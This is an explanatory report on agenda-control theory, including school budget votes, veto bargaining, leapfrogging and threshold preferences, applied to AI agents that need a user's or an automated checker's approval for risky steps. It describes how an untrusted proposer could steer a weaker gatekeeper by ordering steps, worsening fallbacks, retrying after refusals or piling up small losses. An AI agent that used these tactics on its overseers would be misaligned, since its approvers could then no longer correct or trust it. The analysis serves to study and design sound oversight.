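# How an untrusted proposer can steer a trusted gatekeeper through the choice and order of proposals

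## What does it mean to propose without the power to decide?

Agenda control is the power to choose which proposals come up for a decision, and in what order. Someone can have this power without the power to decide. For example, the chair of a legislative committee may bring forward a bill that only the members can pass, and a school board may draft a budget that only the voters can adopt. Economists and political scientists have studied such arrangements for more than half a century, and much of their work is about how much influence a proposer has when every proposal needs someone else's consent.

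A proposer without the power to decide needs a gatekeeper's agreement for every step. But a proposer who picks both the offers and their order may be able to lead the gatekeeper, one approved step at a time, to an outcome the gatekeeper would have refused if it had seen the whole sequence at the start. The power to refuse each step may therefore protect the gatekeeper less than it seems to. The same worry now applies to AI, because companies let AI systems do long tasks on condition that they get approval for the risky steps.

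### A school budget

School districts in New York State hold a budget vote every May under the rules in the New York State Senate's *Vote on school district budgets*. The board drafts a budget, holds a hearing and asks residents to vote yes or no. If they reject the budget, the board may resubmit it, submit a revised one, or adopt a contingency budget without another vote. If they vote no a second time, the board must adopt a contingency budget, because a district may hold no more than two budget votes for the same school year. The board has limited say over a contingency budget, which cannot raise more in tax than the district levied the year before, under the New York State Senate's *Levy of tax for certain purposes without vote; contingency budget* (2019).

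In 2026 voters passed 645 of these budgets and defeated 29, according to NYSUT's *95.7 Percent Passage Rate for School Budgets 2026* (2026), a fact sheet from the state's teachers' union. One of the defeats was in South Country, on Long Island, where the budget needed 60 percent of the vote and got 28.7. The board had already listed what it might cut if the vote failed, including 20 more jobs, field trips and school athletics. News 12, a local broadcaster, reported that a contingency budget would cut another $9 million from the budget voters had just rejected. The district went back to the voters in June and won, according to Belmont's report for the union, *New Yorkers back public schools in state's budget revotes* (2026).

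None of this suggests that the board tricked anyone. It is an ordinary case, and it has all the parts that the theory needs.

The *proposer* chooses what to put forward and when, but cannot put anything into effect alone. Here the proposer is the board. Political scientists usually call a proposer an "agenda setter", the term that Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, gave to a group with a monopoly over what goes before the voters. The *gatekeeper* accepts or refuses each proposal, and may be an electorate, a committee, one person or one computer program.

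The *fallback* is what holds if the gatekeeper refuses the current proposal. In South Country's second vote, it was the contingency budget. It is also called the status quo, the default or the reversion point. "Status quo" can mislead because the fallback may differ from how things are now. A refusal in South Country would have changed the schools a good deal.

The *acceptance set* is the set of proposals that the gatekeeper would accept against a given fallback, so a gatekeeper has one for each fallback. For example, a resident who would vote down an expensive school budget if the alternative were last year's budget might well vote for it if the alternative were a school without sports.

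Finally, the *agenda* is the ordered list of proposals that go to the gatekeeper. A proposer can fix the list in advance or choose each proposal after seeing the verdict on the last. South Country's agenda had two proposals, and the board could finalize the June one after seeing the result of the May one.

Political science often uses "gatekeeper" for the opposite role. *Gatekeeping*, by Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel, applies the word to an actor who moves first and can enforce the status quo alone. *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, by Shepsle and Weingast (1987), describes congressional committees that "open the gates" by bringing a proposal forward. In that usage, the gatekeeper keeps proposals off the floor, which is something a proposer does. In this report, the gatekeeper is always the party that accepts or rejects a proposal already made.

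### An agent that has to ask

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as running commands or filling in web forms. Many agents must ask permission before taking some actions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent trained to ask the user before finalizing anything that affects the outside world, such as a purchase or an email. The agent is the proposer and the user is the gatekeeper. If the user rejects an email, the fallback is that it isn't sent.

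In this design the agent has to recognize which actions it should ask about. OpenAI found that it did so for 91 percent of relevant actions in general, which the company considers an underestimate, and for 100 percent of financial transactions. A school board, by contrast, doesn't get to decide whether its budget needs a vote. Other designs set the limit outside the agent. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and has to request approval to go beyond it.

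The gatekeeper used to be a person in nearly all of these products, but some now use an automated check. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked its users to approve commands one by one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on most individual and team plans have sent commands to an automated check since August 2026, unless the user has chosen otherwise. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Codex has a similar option, in which a second agent decides in the user's place. After a refusal in either product, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. Claude Code goes back to manual approval after three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session.

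A system may be confined to proposing even if it has the skill to act alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, so developers can require even a very able agent to consult someone before each action. The paper describes five levels, named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the approver level, which is the relevant one here, the agent shows the user its plan but does not seek feedback on it. It comes back only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action. The user therefore judges single steps but not the plan that connects them. The paper leaves open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential, and how to keep approval from becoming automatic.

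Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four ways an agent could go wrong without a gate. It may be overeager and do more than the user wanted, make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, be hijacked by instructions planted in a file or web page, or be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing misalignment in practice at the time. Only a misaligned agent has a hidden aim, so "untrusted" here means that the gatekeeper cannot assume the proposer wants what the gatekeeper wants, not that the proposer is malicious. This can be true of well-meaning people too. Romer and Rosenthal remark that the typical proposer in a school referendum is a superintendent who may sincerely believe that more spending is good for the community.

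The checker is often the weaker of the two because whoever deploys an agent wants the final decision made by something they trust more, and that is often not the newest and most capable system. If they trusted the agent enough to let it decide, they would not need the gate. A checker that must rule on every risky action also has to be fast and inexpensive to run. Anthropic's automated check, as first described, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which can be less capable than the agent it judges. Human checkers have limits too. Feng and colleagues allow that some material may be so complex that a user who steps in adds errors the agent would have avoided.

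### From the starting point to the final outcome

The school vote and the agent's requests have the same structure. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest version of it, modeling a legislature in which one participant makes all the proposals. (Romer and Rosenthal studied a single vote rather than a sequence.) The model is as follows, in slightly different notation.

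There is a starting point, $x_0$, which neither side chooses. There are $T$ rounds. In round $t$ the proposer puts forward some proposal $a_t$, and the gatekeeper compares it with the fallback of the moment, $x_{t-1}$. Write $A(x)$ for the acceptance set when the fallback is $x$. Then:

- if $a_t$ is in $A(x_{t-1})$, the proposal passes and becomes the new fallback, so $x_t = a_t$;
- if it is not, the fallback stays as it was, so $x_t = x_{t-1}$.

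The final outcome, $x_T$, is whatever is in place after the last round. An outcome is *reachable* from $x_0$ if some series of individually accepted proposals leads to it.

Writing the verdict as $A(x)$ assumes that it depends only on the proposal and the current fallback. Such a gatekeeper is short-sighted, judging each proposal as if it were the last. The voters in Ali and colleagues' model know everything that has happened so far and think about what will come next. The basic structure is the same, but their verdicts can also depend on the history and on the number of rounds left.

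The *whole-outcome test* asks whether the gatekeeper would accept the final outcome in place of the original starting point, that is, whether $x_T$ is in $A(x_0)$. With one round, the gatekeeper has already made this comparison in its only decision. With ten rounds, the gatekeeper may accept ten proposals, each compared with the fallback just before it, without anyone ever comparing the final outcome with the starting point. The power to propose is fairly harmless if every reachable outcome would pass the test, but if some would fail it, a proposer may be able to get them anyway. In committees, a well-known reason an outcome can pass every step and still fail the test is the majority cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

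The test has to account for the gatekeeper learning along the way. A gatekeeper that refuses a plan on Monday and accepts it on Friday, after learning that it is sound, has not been steered anywhere bad. So the test should be whether the gatekeeper, given what it knows at the end, would still choose the final outcome over the starting point.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of requests for single actions but reject 39 percent of whole plans. This hints that people treat steps and wholes differently, but it is weak evidence. Most of the single requests are probably for routine commands, and Anthropic suspects that many users click through them out of habit. People also send plans back when they only want small changes. To show that users approve in pieces what they would refuse whole, someone would have to present the same work to them both ways.

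Much depends on what an acceptance does. In some processes, the first accepted proposal takes effect and there are no more rounds. The fallback stays the same until then, so a short-sighted gatekeeper compares whatever it accepts directly with the starting point. In other processes, including the skeleton above, each accepted proposal becomes the new fallback and the proposer continues from there. Ali and colleagues give the American tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 as an example of a legislature revisiting what it has passed. The cuts were due to expire at the end of 2010, and Senator Dianne Feinstein called the expiry provisions "critical to my decision to support this legislation". Shortly before the expiry date, Congress extended the cuts to 2012.

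The school budget belongs to both kinds, depending on the time span. Within a year, the voters' first yes settles it. Over several years the fallback moves, because this year's tax levy is the ceiling for next year's contingency budget. New York requires districts to send voters a notice before the vote that compares the proposed budget with the contingency budget, and its total spending with the current year's. Both comparisons cover only one step, and the law does not require a comparison with the budget of ten years ago.

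An agent's session is of the second kind, but it differs from the legislative model, where only $x_T$ takes effect and the earlier fallbacks are provisional. An agent's approved actions take effect immediately, and some, like sending an email, cannot be undone. So the "final outcome" of a session has to include everything the agent did along the way, not just the final state of the files.

### What the proposer controls

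A proposer that cannot decide anything still has three levers: what it offers, in what order, and what it never offers.

The proposer also chooses how much to put into one proposal. In principle, a New York board can put a new item of spending to the voters as a separate proposition or include it in the budget, where a resident can vote against it only by voting against the whole budget. An agent may likewise ask for approval of one action or a whole plan.

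Order matters because each accepted proposal can change the fallback. The gatekeeper may compare the same proposal with one fallback in round two and a quite different one in round six, after four more acceptances. A proposer that sees each verdict before choosing its next proposal can also adapt, which it could not do with a list fixed in advance.

Options that are never proposed are the easiest to overlook. Romer and Rosenthal point out that a voter who wants a middling budget cannot get it by rejecting other proposals if the only party able to propose one prefers not to. Real gatekeepers often have a way around this. New York's voters can submit their own propositions, and a person working with an agent can always type a new instruction. An automated checker can usually only rule on the actions submitted to it, so it fits the description of a party that can only accept or refuse better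 than most voters do.

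## How much can a proposer get from one gatekeeper, with one offer or several?

In the simplest case, one proposer makes a single offer to one gatekeeper. Political scientists call this the setter model, and Romer and Rosenthal worked it out for votes on public budgets. The options lie along a line, such as possible sizes of a school budget. The gatekeeper has an ideal point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. The proposer knows these preferences and wants the largest budget it can get.

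Suppose the gatekeeper's ideal is 50, and it dislikes outcomes equally far above and below that. If the fallback is 40, a refusal leaves it 10 away from its ideal, so it will accept anything from 40 to 60. The proposer asks for 60 and gets it, assuming, as Romer and Rosenthal do, that an indifferent voter says yes.

More generally, write $g$ for the gatekeeper's ideal and $x$ for the fallback. The acceptance set is

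$$A(x) = [\,g - |g - x|,\ \ g + |g - x|\,].$$

If the fallback $x$ is below the gatekeeper's ideal $g$, the top of this range is $2g - x$, so the proposer gains one unit for each unit the fallback moves further below the ideal. If the fallback is at or above the ideal, the top of the range is the fallback itself, and the proposer can do no better than keep it.

| Fallback | What the gatekeeper accepts | What the proposer ends up with |
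|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 |
| 40 | 40 to 60 | 60 |
| 50 | only 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 30 to 70 | 70, the fallback |

Few real proposers want an unlimited budget. A proposer whose ideal budget is 65 would ask for 65 when the fallback is 20 and for 60 when it is 40.

All of these outcomes pass the whole-outcome test, as the result of a single offer always does. But the gatekeeper loses the improvement it might have had. Moving from 20 to a budget of 50 would have been a large gain, while moving to 80 is no gain. If rival proposers could propose their own budgets, the standard theory of competition would predict 50 whatever the fallback was.

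The same numbers apply to an electorate if every voter dislikes an outcome above their ideal as much as one equally far below it. The gatekeeper is then the median voter, who has as many people wanting more as wanting less. Otherwise, the deciding voter can change with the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal describe a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge and needs two votes out of three. As the old bridge gets better, the deciding vote passes from one voter to another and back, and the approved budget shrinks. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority approves a new one so expensive that all three voters would prefer a cheaper one. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for a new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one, provided a new bridge is worth building at all.

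### Why a bad fallback helps the proposer

The proposer's gain from a bad fallback does not depend on the symmetry in the numbers above. A gatekeeper that would accept an option over a good fallback would also accept it over a worse one. A worse fallback therefore only adds options to the acceptance set, so the largest option in the set cannot get smaller. Romer and Rosenthal prove the same for an electorate if the worse fallback is worse for at least one voter and better for none, or if both fallbacks are budgets below the median voter's ideal, paid for by the same taxes as the proposal.

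The model implies that voters can end up worse off when they gain more power to refuse, if refusing leaves them with a very bad fallback. Romer and Rosenthal call this result "seemingly perverse and paradoxical". Suppose a school board may spend 40 without asking anyone. Voters with an ideal of 50 end up with 60. If the voters instead demand a say over every dollar, a refusal means no money at all. The fallback drops to 0, and the board can get 100.

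Romer and Rosenthal applied the point to zero-base budgeting, a reform that Congress was considering at the time. Federal programs would have had to justify their whole budgets from zero every five years, and supporters hoped this would eliminate the useless ones. They thought the reform might strengthen the agencies, because most members of Congress would not let a program they valued go to zero, and an overworked committee might approve whatever the agency asked for. As long as the agencies controlled the proposals, a fallback above zero would hold spending down better than a fallback of zero.

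In the model, the law sets the fallback, so the proposer cannot change it. A proposer that can worsen the fallback before making its offer can gain more. Lowering it from 40 to 20, for example, raises the proposer's result from 60 to 80. The worse fallback does not hurt the proposer as long as the offer passes, because the fallback then never takes effect. But if the proposer is unsure what will pass, worsening the fallback is risky, since a refusal would leave the proposer with 20 too.

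Something similar can happen without bad intent. If an AI agent stops to ask for approval halfway through a job, the user may accept a lot just to avoid being left with half-finished work. A gatekeeper is in a better position if refusing leaves the work in decent order.

A proposer may also gain if the gatekeeper believes the fallback is worse than it is. *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks, 1990) extends the setter model to the case where only the proposer knows what a refusal will lead to, so the offer gives the gatekeeper a clue about the fallback.

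### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon offered an unusually good test of the setter model. A school district there could spend a certain amount without a vote and needed the voters' approval for anything more. That amount came from a base that was tied to the district's spending in 1916 and grew by 6 percent a year, so each dollar of the base had become about $25 by 1971. Many districts had a base so low that their fallback was zero. The fallback varied for reasons that school boards in the 1970s could not control, because it depended on what their predecessors had spent in 1916. If competition were setting budgets at the median voter's ideal, the fallback should not have affected them.

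*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) studied 111 Oregon school districts that voted on budgets in 1971. Its statistical model explained the size of each proposal by household income, the local tax cost of a dollar per student, the number of students per family, and the fallback. It also estimated that a district could not keep its schools open with a fallback below $211 per student. The average first proposal was $957 per student. Districts with a fallback just below the threshold proposed 14.3 percent more than comparable districts just above it. The threat of closure was real, since failed votes had shut schools for several months in some districts.

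Above the threshold, the results fit the simple model less well, because proposals rose as the fallback improved, while the model predicts that they fall. In the paper's estimates, doubling the fallback went with a proposal about 14 percent larger, enough to cancel the difference at the threshold, although this figure is imprecise. Ladha and colleagues had left this possibility open, citing *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) as finding that the effect could go either way when the board is unsure who will turn out to vote. One possible reason is that a board with a comfortable fallback has less to lose from a refusal. The Oregon data are therefore good evidence that the threat of closed schools raised budgets, but weaker evidence for the smooth relationship in the table above.

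The voters' beliefs also mattered, because many voters were apparently responding to a fallback worse than the one they faced. Oregon's districts received state grants averaging $229 per student, which counted toward the fallback. Ladha and colleagues estimated that voters overlooked about 97 percent of this money, and could not reject the hypothesis that voters ignored all of it. Voters who knew about the grants would have seen that nearly every district was above the closure threshold.

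Oregon later changed the rule, which gives a second test. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, studied the "safety net" of 1987 to 1990, under which the fallback was at least the previous year's spending. They found that it sharply limited the boards' ability to use the fallback as a threat. This supports the main claim of the model better than a comparison between districts can, because here the rule itself changed. (As in New York, the fallback then moves from year to year.)

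The model seems to fit large districts better than small ones. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley examined 544 New York State districts for the 1975–76 school year. Large districts behaved more like budget-maximizers, while small ones made proposals closer to what the median voter wanted. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, a study of Oregon districts from 1981 to 1986, also found that large districts used low fallbacks and implied school closures to get more spending than voters wanted.

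### Gatekeepers who refuse a bad deal

In the setter model, the gatekeeper accepts an offer of 60 when its fallback is 40, even though refusing would leave it exactly as well off. A real person might not accept.

Eavey and Miller (1983), in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, ran laboratory tests of the economist William Niskanen's theory that a government agency with control of the agenda can impose its favorite among the options the legislature prefers to the status quo. In their experiments, a monopoly on the agenda let its holder bargain with the voters but not impose that favorite. They concluded that agencies and legislatures bargain, and that Niskanen was wrong to treat the legislature as passive.

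In related experiments, however, Altfeld and Miller (1984) found that a monopoly on the agenda could shift what a committee chose. Their paper, *Sources of Bureaucratic Influence*, varied both expertise and agenda control within the same committee setting.

Both findings could be true if, for example, the gatekeeper rejects any offer that isn't at least 4 units closer to its ideal than the fallback is. With a fallback of 40, it would then accept only offers from 44 to 56, so the proposer would get 56 instead of 60. With a fallback of 20, the proposer would get 76 instead of 80. The gatekeeper keeps a little of the gain, but the proposer still does much better when the fallback is worse for the gatekeeper.

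A gatekeeper of this kind must be willing to risk a worse outcome by holding out. If the proposer misjudges it and offers 58, the gatekeeper refuses and ends up with 40, which it likes less. People often turn down ungenerous offers even when refusing leaves them worse off. An automated checker that tests only whether a proposal is acceptable will not do this unless its designers build in a demand for something better, so the laboratory results may be a poor guide to how such a checker would fare.

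### Trying again after a refusal

So far we have assumed that the proposer knows exactly what the gatekeeper would accept. A gatekeeper with an ideal of 50 and a fallback of 40 might refuse 60 in the hope of a better offer, but the proposer knows that 60 is acceptable and has no reason to propose anything lower. The political scientist David Primo proved in 2002 that, with one gatekeeper and options along a line, such a proposer gets no more from repeated offers than from a single one.

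The result changes if the proposer is unsure of the gatekeeper's ideal. Suppose the fallback is 0 and the proposer's own ideal is 100. There is an 80 percent chance that the gatekeeper is "easy", with an ideal of 60, and a 20 percent chance that it is "tough", with an ideal of 40. The tough gatekeeper would accept anything up to 80, and the easy one anything up to 120, including 100. With a single offer, the proposer can ask for 80 and be sure of getting it, or ask for 100 with an 80 percent chance of getting it, so the average outcome is 80 either way.

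If the proposer can try again after a refusal, it can offer a short-sighted gatekeeper 100 first and then drop to 80 if refused. The easy gatekeeper takes the 100 and the tough one takes the 80, for an average of 96, which is as much as the proposer could get if it knew which gatekeeper it faced. Against a short-sighted gatekeeper, the right to retry is therefore a pure gain for the proposer, and a limit on the number of refusals protects the gatekeeper. Claude Code applies such a limit to an AI agent by returning to manual approval after three refusals in a row.

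Romer and Rosenthal (1979) studied a similar situation, in which the proposer does not know who will vote and the voters do not consider that it may try again. They found that the proposer should plan a series of smaller and smaller budgets. The Oregon boards mostly didn't do this. Voters in 69 of the 111 districts passed a budget on the first try. In the other 42, Ladha and colleagues found that 16 of the second proposals were identical to the first, 3 were slightly larger, and only 10 were more than 2 percent smaller. Even so, 25 of these districts passed a budget on the second try, 13 on the third and 4 on the fourth.

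Ladha and colleagues suggest that voters approved what they had just rejected because the electorate had changed. They cite a school district in Michigan where a budget failed and then passed unaltered, after more women with school-age children came to vote. Some people may also have switched sides as closure came nearer. So a proposer may not need to improve its offer if it can expect a different or more worried gatekeeper next time.

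### The Coase conjecture

A gatekeeper that looks ahead is harder to exploit, because it may refuse one offer to get a better one. President Obama did this in July 2016, when he vetoed a bill but said he would sign it if Congress sent it back with his concerns addressed. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) begins with his veto message and asks how much a proposer can get from a gatekeeper who may be doing the same.

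An argument that the economist Ronald Coase made in 1972 gives a reason to expect that the proposer can get very little. A monopolist selling something durable would like to charge its keenest customers a high price first and then cut the price for everyone else. But the keen customers expect the cut, so they wait. If the seller can change its price quickly and customers lose little by waiting, hardly anyone pays the high price, and the seller ends up charging about what the least keen customer would pay. Economists call this the *Coase conjecture*, and later proved versions of it for a seller bargaining with one buyer.

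The same reasoning applies to the proposer who starts at 100. After a refusal, it thinks the gatekeeper is more likely to be tough, so it has reason to come down to 80. An easy gatekeeper expects this. Its ideal is 60, so 80 is only 20 away and 100 is 40 away. If the delay matters little to it, it will refuse 100 and wait for 80, even though 100 is much better for it than the fallback. Ali and colleagues show that if offers only ever decline and both sides are patient, the proposer's average result cannot be much above 80, so the gain from trying again disappears.

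A short-sighted gatekeeper compares the offer with the fallback, while a far-sighted one compares it with the offer it expects next. The proposer cannot credibly promise to stay at 100, because once the gatekeeper has refused, the proposer does better by proposing less.

### Leapfrogging

Ali and colleagues found a way around this, which they call *leapfrogging*. The proposer starts with a low offer and raises it after a refusal.

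In the example, the first offer is just under 20. If the gatekeeper refuses, the proposer will ask for 100 from then on. A tough gatekeeper would never accept 100, which is further from its ideal of 40 than the fallback of 0 is. It must therefore choose between about 20 now and 0 forever, so it accepts the first offer. An easy gatekeeper's ideal of 60 is halfway between 20 and 100. Because the offer is slightly under 20, this gatekeeper is willing to wait one round for 100, so it refuses and thereby reveals that it is easy.

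The only gatekeeper that might have led the proposer to ask for just 80 has already accepted, so the proposer now asks for 100 and gets it. On average, the proposer gets about 84, compared with 80 from a single offer.

Leapfrogging depends on the gatekeeper having an ideal somewhere in the middle, so that an offer can be too small as well as too large. A shop could not do it, because every customer prefers a lower price. A very low opening price would attract everyone, including those willing to pay the most.

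The gain is modest with two possible gatekeepers, but the idea extends to a whole range of possible ideals. Ali and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a patient proposer can do almost as well as if it could commit in advance to an entire series of offers. In one version they construct, the proposer first offers the status quo. Gatekeepers whose ideals are only a little above the status quo accept, because every later offer would be too high for them. If the gatekeeper rejects the first offer, the proposer makes a high offer and then comes down in small steps to a floor. It can hold that floor because the gatekeepers who would have made it worth going lower have already accepted the first offer.

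This result is one possible outcome when both sides reason well. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing its own, and the same bargaining problem can have several. Ali and colleagues also describe one that fits Coase's prediction, in which the proposer starts high and gives way so quickly that the gatekeeper gets roughly its own ideal, unless that ideal is extreme. Which equilibrium occurs depends on the two sides' expectations of each other, which Ali and colleagues describe as "norms". A proposer facing an unfavorable norm can do worse with many offers than with one.

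It is hard to say how often anyone leapfrogs in practice. Ali and colleagues call for researchers to look for it in laboratories and in politics. The Oregon boards of 1971 show little sign of it, since the few that raised their budgets after losing a vote did so by less than 3 percent. For leapfrogging to work, the gatekeeper would also have to believe that a refusal will make the next offer higher, which most people don't expect from bargaining.

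### Offering a choice

A proposer can also offer several options at once and let the gatekeeper pick one or refuse them all. For example, a search committee may recommend three candidates, or a bill may let the president spend any amount up to a limit.

A proposer who knows what the gatekeeper wants should make only one offer. If it offers both 50 and 60 to a gatekeeper whose ideal is 50, it will get 50. In the early 1980s, Oregon's rules let boards put two budgets to the voters at the same time. *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2014) uses the elections of 1980 to 1983 to test the prediction that a board should propose only one.

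A menu can help, though, when the proposer is unsure which type of gatekeeper it faces. If it offers a choice between 20 and 100 in the earlier example, the tough gatekeeper picks 20. The easy one is indifferent, and if it picks 100, the proposer averages 84. Leapfrogging gets about the same result by making the two offers one after the other. Compared with an offer of 100 alone, the menu is better for the proposer and for a tough gatekeeper, and no worse for an easy one.

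*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) shows that the best menu for the proposer depends on how likely it thinks each possible gatekeeper ideal is. Suppose the fallback is 0, the proposer wants 100, and every ideal between them is equally likely. The average result is then 50 whether the proposer lets the gatekeeper choose anything from 0 to 100, offers a menu from 60 to 100, or offers only 100, which half of all gatekeepers accept. Equal likelihood is the dividing line between cases where the proposer does better with the full menu and cases where it does better offering only 100.

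If the gatekeeper's ideal is more likely to be close to the fallback than far from it, the proposer does best to offer the whole range, because the gatekeeper would refuse a high demand too often. Kartik and colleagues call this *full delegation*. The gatekeeper often gets exactly what it wants, even though the proposer still controls the agenda completely. If the gatekeeper's ideal is more likely to be close to the proposer's, and the proposer cares only about the average result, it should offer only 100. If the distribution of ideals is bell-shaped, the best menu usually includes everything from some minimum up to 100.

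So a proposer gives more choice to a gatekeeper that it expects to disagree with. Managers in many organizations do the opposite, giving more freedom to subordinates who share their goals, because they want to use those subordinates' knowledge. The proposer offers a choice only to reduce the risk of a refusal, and that risk is lower when the gatekeeper already leans its way. Kartik and colleagues also find that a more risk-averse proposer offers a wider range of options.

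Menus can leave both the proposer and the gatekeeper better off than single offers, even if the two can talk first. A proposer limited to a single offer has to give up the chance of a high outcome to secure a low one. With a menu it can offer both, so it is more willing to compromise.

### When the right to revise hurts the proposer

A proposer with an uncertain gatekeeper may do better if it cannot try again. Evdokimov (2024), in *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, compares a proposer who can keep revising its offer with one who must make a single final offer. Evdokimov considers equilibria with declining offers, leaving leapfrogging aside, and assumes the proposer always wants more.

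Suppose the ideals are again 60 and 40, with an 80 percent chance of the easy gatekeeper, but the proposer no longer has a ceiling of 100. With one final offer, the proposer can ask for 120, the most that the easy gatekeeper would accept, and average 96. If the proposer can revise a rejected offer, the easy gatekeeper waits for the offer of 80 that a tough one would accept, and the proposer averages only about 80, which is about 16 less than with one final offer.

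The result can go the other way when the two possible ideals are further apart. Suppose the tough gatekeeper's ideal is 20, so it accepts nothing above 40. An easy gatekeeper, whose ideal is 60, can now expect an offer of 40 if it refuses. Since 40 is 20 below its ideal, it will accept up to 80, which is 20 above. By revising, the proposer gets about 80 from an easy gatekeeper and 40 from a tough one. With a single offer, it can get 40 for certain or 120 only if the gatekeeper is easy. If the chance of an easy gatekeeper is 25 percent, revising is better, with an average of 50 against 40. At 80 percent, the single offer is better, with 96 against 72. The two are equal at 50 percent.

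Limiting the proposer to one vote therefore sometimes helps it, by letting it make a threat that it could not otherwise keep to. Against the short-sighted gatekeeper described above, the same rule would only hurt the proposer. Whether a limit on retries protects the gatekeeper depends on whether the gatekeeper looks ahead.

Evdokimov finds a similarly surprising result in committees, where requiring more votes can help the proposer. Under a stricter requirement, the proposer has to make a smaller offer if it falls back on pleasing tough voters. Suppose this lowers the next offer from 40 to 30. An informed voter whose ideal is 60 will then accept up to 90 instead of 80, because rejecting leads to a worse outcome. The worse next offer helps the proposer in the same way as a bad status quo. This can happen when one voter is much better informed than the others and the voters' ideals are moderately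 far apart.

Acceptance is final in all of these models, so a gatekeeper gives away less by accepting than it would if bargaining continued. In the leapfrogging example, the tough gatekeeper reveals that its ideal is 40 when it accepts 20. If 20 then became the new fallback and the proposer could make another offer, that gatekeeper would accept anything up to 60.

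## Can a series of approved steps leave a single gatekeeper worse off than at the start?

When each accepted proposal becomes the new fallback, as in an AI agent's session, a natural worry is that enough small steps could lead a gatekeeper to any outcome.

Under some fairly ordinary conditions, they can't. Suppose there is a single gatekeeper, and four things are true:

- It ranks whole states of affairs consistently, so we can give each state $x$ a value $u(x)$, with higher values for states it likes better.
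- It knows what each proposal would do.
- It accepts a proposal only if the result is at least as good as the present state.
- The present state keeps its value between proposals.

Such a gatekeeper never ends up worse off than it started, and the proof is short. If it accepts the proposal $a_t$ in round $t$, then $x_t = a_t$, and it accepted only because $u(a_t) \ge u(x_{t-1})$. If it refuses, then $x_t = x_{t-1}$ and nothing has changed. Either way $u(x_t) \ge u(x_{t-1})$, and so over all the rounds

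$$u(x_T) \ge u(x_{T-1}) \ge \dots \ge u(x_0).$$

The final outcome therefore passes the whole-outcome test. The proof holds for any number of rounds and any proposer, however skilled. The gatekeeper only has to be able to tell better from worse. It doesn't have to look ahead or remember anything, and it can be far less capable than the proposer in every other way.

The same reasoning implies that splitting a plan into steps gains the proposer nothing. The tough gatekeeper in the leapfrogging example would at first accept anything up to 80, but nothing above 60 once it has accepted 20. Each acceptance leaves the acceptance set the same or smaller, so a single offer at the start could have won the proposer anything it can reach in ten steps. A proposer that still prefers to go step by step either has a practical reason, such as work that has to happen in stages, or is relying on one of the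 four conditions to fail.

(Because $u$ values whole states, it already takes account of how the parts of a plan affect each other. A gatekeeper that judges each part by itself is in a different position, which a later section takes up.)

### Better options that disappear

A gatekeeper can end up no worse off than at the start and still miss a much better outcome. Suppose a town manager must approve any use of an empty lot, and a developer proposes a thirty-year parking lease. The empty lot is worth 0 to the town and the lease is worth 1. A clinic would be worth 10, but the lease would prevent building one. A short-sighted manager compares the lease only with the empty lot and signs, leaving the town 1 better off than before but 9 worse off than it could have been.

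The developer can do this without hiding the possibility of a clinic. The manager can only accept or refuse proposals, so refusing the lease leads to a clinic only if someone later proposes one. If the lot would otherwise stay empty forever, accepting the lease is better. Refusing is better on average only if the chance of a later clinic proposal is above 10 percent.

The manager could count the loss of the clinic against the lease. But to decide how much weight to give that loss, the manager has to guess what the developer would propose next, and so can no longer judge the lease as if it were the last proposal. The no-loss result guarantees that a short-sighted gatekeeper won't end up worse off than at the start, but not that the gatekeeper will get a fair share of what was available.

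### Losses too small to refuse

Now suppose the gatekeeper lets small losses through. It accepts any proposal that costs it no more than some tolerance $\varepsilon$, so the rule becomes $u(a_t) \ge u(x_{t-1}) - \varepsilon$. After $n$ steps, the guarantee is only

$$u(x_n) \ge u(x_0) - n\varepsilon.$$

A proposer that gains from the gatekeeper's losses can push the total loss to this limit. If the gatekeeper tolerates a loss of 1 per step, fifty steps can take it from 100 to 50, although it would have refused a single step from 100 to 98.

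Many gatekeepers can't detect small losses, though few would knowingly accept them. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) develops a theory of preference for people with limited powers of discrimination. In Luce's best-known example, quoted in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010), a person prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. There are 401 cups, the first with one cube and each later cup with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The person can't tell any cup from its neighbor and so is indifferent between them, but still prefers the first cup to the last.

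Luce called a preference of this kind a *semiorder*. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later proved that, for a finite set of options, any semiorder works as if there were a value $u$ and a fixed threshold $\delta$, with the person preferring $x$ to $y$ exactly when

$$u(x) > u(y) + \delta.$$

Whether such a gatekeeper can be led into a loss depends on what it does when it notices no difference. If it accepts everything that isn't noticeably worse, it has a tolerance of $\delta$, and a proposer can lead it from the first cup to the last. If it accepts only what is noticeably better, every step it takes is a real gain and the no-loss result holds again. The two gatekeepers perceive differences equally well and differ only in where they put the burden of proof. The stricter one turns down many real improvements because they are too small for it to notice.

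### The self-torturer

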